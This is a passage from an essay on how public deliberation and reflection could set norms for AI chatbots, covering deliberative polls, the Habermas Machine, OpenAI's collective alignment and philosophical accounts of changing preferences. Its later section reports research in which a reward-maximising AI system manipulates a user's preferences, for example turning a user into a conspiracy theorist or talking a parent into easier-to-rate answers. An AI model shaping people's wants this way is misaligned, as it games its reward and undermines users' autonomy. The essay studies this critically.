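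Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises, with 300 people each, and found that people rated moral graph elicitation higher than Polis on every question about legitimacy. The interview may well have let them express themselves better, but people may also enjoy having an interviewer take an interest in their views for 15 minutes.

### A weekend on chatbots

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave, with participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people deliberated over a weekend, while a control group of 1,108 only answered the surveys. The deliberators met by video in small groups, with an automated moderator.

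One of the clearest changes was that participants became less willing to let a chatbot use a person's past conversations to improve its service without telling that person.

| Country | In favour before | In favour after | Change in average rating | Change compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% | 30% | −1.06 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 34% | 25% | −0.91 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 45% | 38% | −0.70 | −0.49 |
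| United States | 44% | 34% | −0.97 | −0.60 |

The difference from the control group was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. Meanwhile, participants became more willing to let chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could delete them. In the United States, support rose from 67% to 78%. So participants drew a sharper line between using data openly and using it secretly, rather than just becoming more suspicious of chatbots.

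The control group matters more for another proposal, that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user isn't informed. Ratings of this proposal fell significantly in all four countries.

| Country | Deliberators | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.61 | −0.09 | −0.52 |
| Germany | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| Spain | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| United States | −0.54 | −0.12 | −0.42 |

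Only the Brazilian difference was significant. In Germany most of the fall also occurred among people who had done nothing but answer two surveys.

Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Their tables show 30 significant differences, including 11 in Spain but only four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance. The weekend therefore changed some opinions, but for most proposals it had no clear effect on the average response beyond the effect of answering the survey twice.

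### New opinions and unchanged ones

Some of the change in opinion came from people who started without a view. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share who answered "don't know" fell from 13% to 5%, and fewer people chose the middle of the scale. Many of the new supporters had probably formed a view for the first time, so they had no first reaction for reflection to improve.

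Participants also learned more about the subject. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. The share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points across the four countries, apparently because the invitation made people curious. Some opinions may therefore have changed because people tried a chatbot, not because of the discussions. That could be a good reason to change one's mind, but such changes would be little evidence of the effects of group deliberation.

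The control group did not perfectly match the deliberators. The researchers assigned volunteers to the two groups at random, but only 39% of those invited to deliberate for a weekend took part, compared with 74% of the control group, who only had to fill in a form. Before the event, the German deliberators differed significantly from the German control group on 13 of the 36 proposals. For instance, they were 1.1 points more negative about romance with chatbots. Comparing how much each group's views changed removes the effect of different starting points, but the people who turned up to deliberate may also have been readier to change their minds.

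Chang and colleagues say the opinions that did not shift are also noteworthy, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. If this were true of individuals, it would be useful evidence of stability under challenge. But an average can stay steady, as Americans' did on one proposal about using AI in human relationships (5.91 before and 5.92 after), while individuals move in both directions. In *Beyond Polarization*, a rank-order analysis of the same forum suggests there was plenty of individual movement, most of which also occurred in the control group.

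Stanford has since held several more such events. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, with participants from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa. The participants viewed agents positively but wanted control over them, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks in ways they couldn't see. As in 2023, they used AI tools more afterwards.

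Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event, with control groups, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. A month later, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum involving several companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. Sharing a forum makes it harder for any one company to choose the questions that suit it.

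### Writing a statement together

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, helps a group produce a statement that all its members can endorse, which a deliberative poll does not do. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions of British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The groups usually had five members and took about 15 minutes to discuss each question. The same procedure could produce norms for AI.

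1. **Opinions.** Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and usually some reasons.
2. **Draft statement.** A language model writes many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the best. Members then rank several of these drafts themselves.
3. **Critiques.** Each person privately criticises the winning draft.
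4. **Revision.** The system writes new statements that take the critiques into account. Members rank these too, and finally choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Members never talk to each other directly, so nobody can interrupt them or make them feel foolish. Suppose Ruth's group used the system. It might draft a statement that the parent should set a homework hour and explain why. Ruth could object that nobody has asked the boy what is wrong, and the revised statement might have the parent talk with him before setting any rules. The woman who suspects trouble at school would also be able to make her point uninterrupted, though the system might still leave it out.

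Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. This might be because people like whatever they have just worked on. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had another set of participants write critiques and then compare statements that used the critiques with statements that ignored them. These participants still preferred the statements that used the critiques.

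### Did people's own views converge?

The researchers also asked people for their own positions before and after the discussions. They measured agreement in a group as

group agreement = percentage on the larger side − percentage on the smaller side.

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority of a three-to-two group in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%.

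In a comparison condition, people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not rise. These people could also see which side most of their group was on, so simple conformity is a less likely explanation for the convergence seen with group statements. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged when a human mediator had written the statement that the group preferred, so the AI may not be essential.

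But the comparison doesn't rule out that people who ranked, criticised and approved a joint statement came to feel it was partly theirs and adjusted their answers to match. Researchers could test this by having some participants go through the same steps with the opinions of a group they didn't belong to. If these participants moved just as far towards the other group's views as people move towards their own group's, the content of the statement probably persuaded them. Loyalty would be a better explanation if people moved only towards the views of their own group.

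The majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. The statements, however, shifted towards the minority after the critiques. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the researchers estimated from the text that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 after the critiques. The minority therefore had more influence on the final text than its numbers would suggest, even though its members were more likely than others to change sides. A group's influence on the text can thus be a misleading guide to how its members' opinions moved.

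People's own accounts also suggest that endorsing a statement is different from changing one's mind. In 60% of discussions participants said their view had not changed, and in 30% that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two-thirds of discussions they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. A careful compromise may express what someone thinks better than a paragraph they wrote in five minutes. It may also be broad enough for people who disagree to read it in different ways. Tessler and colleagues accept that some people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair.

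The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. In this virtual citizens' assembly, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert witnesses, so they had only each other's knowledge to draw on. The system does not check facts either, so a group's statement may well include a falsehood that everyone in the group believes.

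The assembly met once a week for three weeks, but each session covered three new questions. Participants gave their positions immediately before and after each session. With little extra effort, the researchers could have repeated the first week's questions in the third week and learned whether the new views on prisons had lasted two weeks.

### Letting cases change the rules

All these procedures start from either principles or cases, whereas reflective equilibrium requires people to move back and forth between the two. Some companies now do part of this. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the company's attempt to revise it using judgments from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four replies to at least five prompts and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same replies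 according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time.

Where people's judgments disagreed with the rules, either a researcher or a language model looked for a change to the rules that would fit those judgments better. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed some and rejected others. This process let people's judgments about cases change the rules, but it gave people no chance to reconsider their judgments in light of the rules. Suppose Ruth ranks a reply that tells the parent exactly what to do above one that explores the options. OpenAI could have shown her the rule that her preferred reply broke, explained the reason for it, and asked whether she wanted to keep her ranking, since she might have decided that the rule was right.

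OpenAI acknowledges several of these limits. Participants considered each behaviour in isolation, so someone could judge, without thinking about children's safety, whether a chatbot should write erotica. The company also says better methods would allow more time for deliberation, and that it did not check its final proposals with the participants.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how consistently people rank the same replies. If people departed from their settled preferences one time in ten, because they were tired or the replies were nearly equal, even rules that matched those preferences perfectly would get only 90% agreement. Some of the 20% disagreement may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, and a company that revised its rules to remove it would be fitting them to random variation. Asking some participants to rank the same replies again a week later would show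 how much agreement was possible.

Chen and Zhang proposed a more permanent role for cases in 2023, with judgments about past cases guiding new ones, as precedents do in law. Feng and colleagues suggested a similar collection of cases, in which experts identify the features that matter, a language model varies them and the public judges the results. These variations could expose inconsistencies, such as Ruth opposing a homework hour but wanting to make a girl practise the piano. Klingefjord and colleagues object that Chen and Zhang's approach requires someone to decide in advance who the experts are. Precedents can also keep an AI consistent with a judgment after the people who made that judgment have abandoned it.

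Konya and colleagues (2023) involved both the public and experts in writing policies for AI assistants. They used large online dialogues to find points of agreement, had a language model turn these into draft policies, and asked both groups to help refine the drafts before a final vote. In *STELA* (2024), Bergman and colleagues discussed chatbots' replies with members of four underrepresented communities in the United States and developed rules from what they said. Both procedures let people's reactions reshape the rules. But a vote at the end of drafting measures support for the finished text, not whether each supporter would give the same answer later.

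Brophy argues that AI developers should adopt the whole of wide reflective equilibrium. He says methods such as Anthropic's constitutional training already resemble it, because they repeatedly compare a model's answers with general principles, but they revise the answers much more readily than the principles. He wants both to be open to revision in light of outside evidence. For example, if research shows that the wording of a question sways people, developers should give less weight to judgments that depend on the wording.

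Brophy also recalls that Rawls limited majority rule because he was surer of freedom of conscience than of the idea that whatever the majority wants is just. The two conflict when a majority wants to restrict other people's freedom of conscience. The same reasoning would limit every procedure here that chooses norms by counting support. If most participants wanted chatbots to discourage people from leaving their religion, developers would have a reason to refuse, however stable that majority was.

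Brophy's proposal is conceptual, and he does not test it with participants. He also leaves open whose equilibrium the developers should seek. A company's staff could adjust principles and judgments until they fit together, but the result might reflect only what the staff had in common. Public forums could supply the judgments, but participants would need to see how the company had used their judgments and have a chance to object.

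### Who was asked again?

Researchers have not followed participants for long in the procedures that involve the most reflection. The longest follow-up was in a study that did not ask participants to deliberate.

| Project | What people could revise | Last reported measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The list of statements, by adding to it | Votes during the exercise |
| Moral graph elicitation | Their own values card | Questions after the process, with no repeat of the votes |
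| Meta and Stanford forum, 2023 | Their own ratings | Survey after the weekend |
| Habermas Machine | The group's statement and their own positions | End of each session |
| OpenAI's public input | Nothing, though their rankings could change the rules | When they ranked the replies |
| *PRISM-X* | Their own earlier description of how AI should behave | About 22 months later |

*PRISM-X* shows that researchers can find participants again after nearly two years. But its participants saw their old answers before giving new ones, and they had not taken part in a deliberation, so the study can't show whether the effects of deliberation fade.

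The best available evidence on how long deliberated views about AI might last comes from deliberation on other subjects. After America in One Room, less than a third of the shift on immigration remained ten months later. If Brazilians' views on chatbots' secret use of past conversations faded at the same rate, a difference of 1.15 points from the control group would shrink to about 0.3. These views might fade more slowly, since people who use chatbots every week are regularly reminded why privacy matters, or faster, if people get used to chatbots that remember everything and come to like it.

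A follow-up survey could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would question the deliberators and the control group again after a month and after a year, without showing them their earlier answers, and ask how much they had used chatbots in the meantime. If the two groups' answers gradually converged, the effect of the weekend would have worn off. If the answers still differed even as everyone gained experience with chatbots, the discussion would have given the deliberators something that using a chatbot did not.

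## When the first and the later judgment differ, which should count?

The judgment with the better reasons behind it should count, whether it came first or last, but a record of someone's answers rarely shows which one that is. Keswani and colleagues raise this problem for designers of AI systems, asking whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average, or neither when someone's moral preferences change.

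Suppose Ruth is helping to decide how a chatbot should reply to the parent in the homework case. On a scale from 0 (set firm rules) to 100 (find out what draws the boy), she answers 80 in March and 20 in April.

| Rule | What the chatbot would tell the parent |
|---|---|
| Follow the earlier judgment | Ask the boy what he likes about the computer before setting any rules |
| Follow the later judgment | Start a compulsory homework hour tonight |
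| Follow the average, 50 | Set half an hour of homework, then ask him about the computer |
| Follow neither | Explain both approaches and let the parent choose |

Averaging Ruth's two answers makes sense if both are noisy reports of one settled view. If their errors are independent and of the same typical size, the average will typically be about 29% closer to that view than either answer alone. But if her view moved from 80 to 20, she may never have held a view of 50. Some choices also have no midpoint, such as which of two patients gets a kidney. Following neither judgment works well for a chatbot, because the parent can decide, but a hospital with one kidney still has to choose a recipient.

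Engineers already have methods for handling changed answers. Keswani and colleagues mention some that give recent choices more weight and others that allow for mistaken choices. To choose between them, developers need to know whether someone was learning or just getting tired. Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and in some cases pointing out inconsistencies to them.

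### Does the later judgment rest on more?

People usually favour the later judgment because it can draw on everything the person knew before and what they have learned since. If Ruth spent the weeks between her answers watching her daughter settle into a timetable, she had evidence in April that she lacked in March.

But a later judgment can also be worse, because people forget things, get tired and come under pressure. Most of the change in policy views at the America in One Room weekend faded within ten months, so a rule that always favours the latest judgment would discard most of that change. We can't tell whether that would be a loss just from knowing which judgment came later.

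People sometimes make the earlier judgment because they expect to change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Which request has the stronger claim depends on why she changed her mind, and the assistant might not be able to tell that from her message. If she is just hungry, the earlier request does, because she made it with such moments in mind. If her doctor has since told her that diet has nothing to do with her illness, the later request does.

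Favouring the latest judgment also leaves no natural place to stop. If Ruth's April judgment replaces her March one only because it is later, a May judgment would replace it for the same reason. A developer who has to train a model in April would be following her April view because of the training schedule.

### Would she accept how her view was formed?

Some philosophers look at how a person came to hold a value instead of when. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) explains what makes a desire a person's own, using "desire" broadly enough to include values. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's three conditions, which are roughly as follows.

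1. The person did not resist the way the desire developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose we show Ruth how she came to favour firm rules. If the argument about arithmetic convinced her, she will probably have no objection. If three evenings of fighting with her daughter changed her mind, she may say that she should not have let them decide a question about somebody else's son. The test can also count against a first reaction. Ruth might disown her March answer if she learned that reading about the intrusive employer first had swayed her.

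Christman looks at a person's history because someone can be brainwashed so thoroughly that all their desires fit together. They may then live by those desires for the rest of their life. Checking whether Ruth's principles and judgments agree would not detect this, and neither would asking her again every year.

But people may approve of the process that misled them. A group that taught Ruth to distrust her own judgment could also have taught her to be grateful for the lesson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general objection that manipulation or oppression can taint people's reflections about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. If we then ask whether she would approve of how she came to approve, the same question arises again, without end.

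Christman's second and third conditions are meant to stop this regress. He criticises the simpler test of whether people still identify with a desire once they know where it came from, because severe conditioning could control that reaction too. But somebody has to decide what inhibits reflection. Christman doesn't want to ban particular methods, since a person could autonomously choose almost any of them. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to remove a craving. If no method is always illegitimate, an outsider needs to know a good deal about Ruth before saying that she reflected badly.

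Mele also points out that the third condition, as written, concerns only the person's reflection on how the desire developed. The father who favours firm rules might have adopted them for good reasons with an older son who needed them. He would meet the condition even if he now applies them without thought to a younger son who is nothing like his brother. According to Mele, Christman said in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

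The test is still useful for catching influences that people would reject if they knew about them, but in practice they often don't know. For example, people in the choice blindness experiments who defended answers they had never given would have described the history of those answers wrongly.

### When a settled preference is a warning

A preference can also be stable because the person has given up hope of anything else. The standard example in Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person has unconsciously adjusted it to what they can get. He argues that the fox's lack of desire for the grapes doesn't justify keeping them from him, because the fox stopped wanting them only when he thought he couldn't have them.

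Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. She also reports a 1944 survey near Calcutta, discussed by the economist Amartya Sen. About 46% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. If a researcher had asked the widows again a month later, their answers might well have been very stable.

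Something similar could happen with the homework question. Suppose a mother who works every evening favours firm rules because she has no time to sit with her son and find out what draws him to the computer. She will give the same answer each week while she works those shifts. A developer could mistake her consistency for a settled belief in discipline. Asking what she would do if her evenings were free might give a better idea of her values.

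Elster suggests that changes based on learning tend to be irreversible, while adaptive preferences reverse when circumstances do. For example, someone with adaptive preferences may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving back. The women in Andhra Pradesh seem to have learned something by this test because, according to Nussbaum, they would not choose to return to their old way of living. But some people who join a cult would not choose to return to their old lives either, so unwillingness to go back is not enough to show that someone has learned something.

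Nussbaum argues that adapting our desires to what is possible is often good for us. A child who wants to fly like a bird is probably better off dropping the idea, and most people who dream of being great opera singers eventually settle for something else. She thinks we need an account of what everyone has a right to if we are to explain why giving up on clean water is different, and that asking people what they want cannot supply that account by itself.

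That gives whoever writes the account a great deal of power. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, warns that wrongly dismissing a person's preference as adaptive may also mean dismissing her as a moral agent. Nussbaum doesn't want governments to force people to take up the opportunities on her list, but Terlazzo thinks the list can still be disrespectful to people whose idea of a good life excludes some of those opportunities. Others doubt that adaptive preferences always fall short of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Marilyn Friedman's view that a woman could, in principle, reflect critically and choose to stay in an abusive relationship.

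A chatbot can avoid the hardest part of this dispute by offering options without overriding anyone's judgment. It could give the mother the timetable she asked for and also mention a free homework club, which she can ignore.

### When the AI causes the change

The choice becomes harder if the AI can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues study this with an extension of the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts, the world changes, the system receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. Usually one fixed set of preferences determines every reward. In their version, the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions can change, including in response to the system's actions, and the same action may earn a different reward after the change. The designer has to decide which version of the person should determine the rewards.

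In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the system shows him a theory at every one of *H* steps, its total is

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

This is above zero whenever there are more than two steps. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

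Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where only the system's action can move the person from one to the other and the change is permanent. If the system can achieve a higher average reward per step after the change than without it, then every strategy that maximises total reward over a long enough period will cause the change. The extra reward eventually exceeds any reward lost in making the change.

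The same could happen with a chatbot that Ruth rates after every conversation. Suppose she gives it 6 out of 10 while she is trying to find out what her daughter enjoys, because that is difficult to help with. If it persuaded her that firm rules were enough, she would give it 8, because timetables are easy to write. She would hate the conversation in which it persuaded her and rate that one 1. The chatbot would lose 5 points in that conversation and gain 2 in each later one, so persuading her would give it a higher total from the third later conversation onwards, whether or not firm rules are better for her daughter.

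Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment counts, and find problems with all of them.

| How the system's actions are scored | Main problem |
|---|---|
| By the person's view at each moment | The system may gain by making the person easier to please |
| By the person's final view | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| By the person's initial view | The system may trap the person in that view |
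| By the views the person would have had without the system | It has no reason to help the person improve on those views |
| By the view at each moment, but the system may not alter how views develop | It may be able to do very little |
| By the person's view of the next step only | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off immediately |
| By one view that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
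| An action strategy must be at least as good as inaction by every view the person could come to hold | Inaction may be the only strategy that qualifies |

Following the initial view can preserve a bad one, even though the system gains nothing by changing the person's judgment. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and bring him back if he begins to lose interest. The system can even push people away from the view it is following. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

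We can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is good or bad. A child who hates reading lessons and later loves books could have exactly the same rewards as Bob. Most people would think the teacher had helped the child and the system had harmed Bob. The cases differ in what Bob and the child came to value and how it happened, which is what Nussbaum and Christman argue about.

These deliberately simple examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real systems would fail in these ways, though Carroll and colleagues note that flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommender systems fit the pattern. They also assume that we can tell how a person's views would have developed without the system, which will be harder once most people use AI every day.

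*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that if developers judge an AI only by whether it satisfies people's stated preferences, they can't tell whether it respects people or shapes what they want. Requiring those preferences to be stable would not solve this, because as long as the system kept showing Bob conspiracy theories, he would tell any researcher who asked that he wanted more.

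### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could learn much more about which judgments should count by randomly assigning people to procedures that give them different reasons to change their minds. Everyone would first answer the homework question and a dozen other value questions in private, choosing one side and giving a reason. They would also answer a few puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A week later, each would go through one of the procedures below and answer again in private. The percentages are invented.

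| Between the two answers | Keep their first answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Read a weak argument for each side | 80% |
| Read the best argument for each side | 68% |
| Read the same best arguments, and learn that six of eight people in an earlier group agreed with them | 75% |
| Read the same best arguments, and learn that six of eight disagreed | 57% |
| Discuss the same best arguments in a moderated group with four people from each side | 64% |

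The 18% switching rate among people who did nothing estimates the **noise**. If their leanings never changed, about half of those who switched should switch back at the next round. The 12-point difference between weak and strong arguments in the table measures the **response to reasons**.

To measure conformity, the researchers would compare the two groups who learned how other people had voted. Both votes would be real, taken from earlier groups that had reached opposite conclusions, and a coin toss would decide which one each participant saw. The two groups read identical arguments, so the 18-point difference between them must come from the vote. Because participants answer privately, this comparison measures trust in the majority but not the wish to fit in. Asking half of the discussion groups to announce their views before answering privately would help to reveal that wish.

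Discussion lowered the figure by another 4 points compared with reading alone. With 400 people in each condition, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, so it could easily miss a 4-point one. The discussion condition would also need more participants, because members of the same discussion group influence one another. If their answers had a correlation of 0.05, groups of eight would require about 35% more people, or 540 instead of 400.

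Six months later, everyone would answer again without seeing their earlier answers. This follow-up would be the most expensive part. If only about a third came back, as in *PRISM-X*, each group of 400 would shrink to roughly 135, enough to detect differences of about 15 points. Paying people well to return would be worth the money.

The researchers would show participants their old answers only after this, and ask those who had changed to explain why. They should then test the explanation. If Ruth says she switched to firm rules because the boy might fall behind in arithmetic, they can ask her about a boy who is top of his class in arithmetic. If she still wants firm rules, arithmetic probably wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

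Finally, the researchers would reveal the coin toss and let people revise their answers. This would apply Christman's test, because hardly anyone would want a coin to settle their values. It would also show how well people can apply the test to themselves. If the two votes had left the groups 18 points apart and learning about the coin toss narrowed that gap by only 3 points, most of the people swayed by the vote would have failed to notice or correct its influence.

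The study would be poor at detecting adaptive preferences, because people's circumstances may not change much in six months of ordinary life. The researchers could ask people what they would choose with more time or money, and look closely at those whose working hours or income changed.

Some results would count against using stability as a sign of wisdom. After hearing the arguments, people might keep wrong answers to the puzzles as often as right ones. On the value questions, weak arguments might change as many minds as strong ones. The most damaging result would be if the people who saw opposite votes still held opposite views six months later, with each group equally consistent. Their views would then depend on which votes they were randomly shown, and asking them again would only produce the same answers. Developers could still use stability to predict whether people would keep supporting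 a policy, but it would give them no reason to think the policy was wiser.
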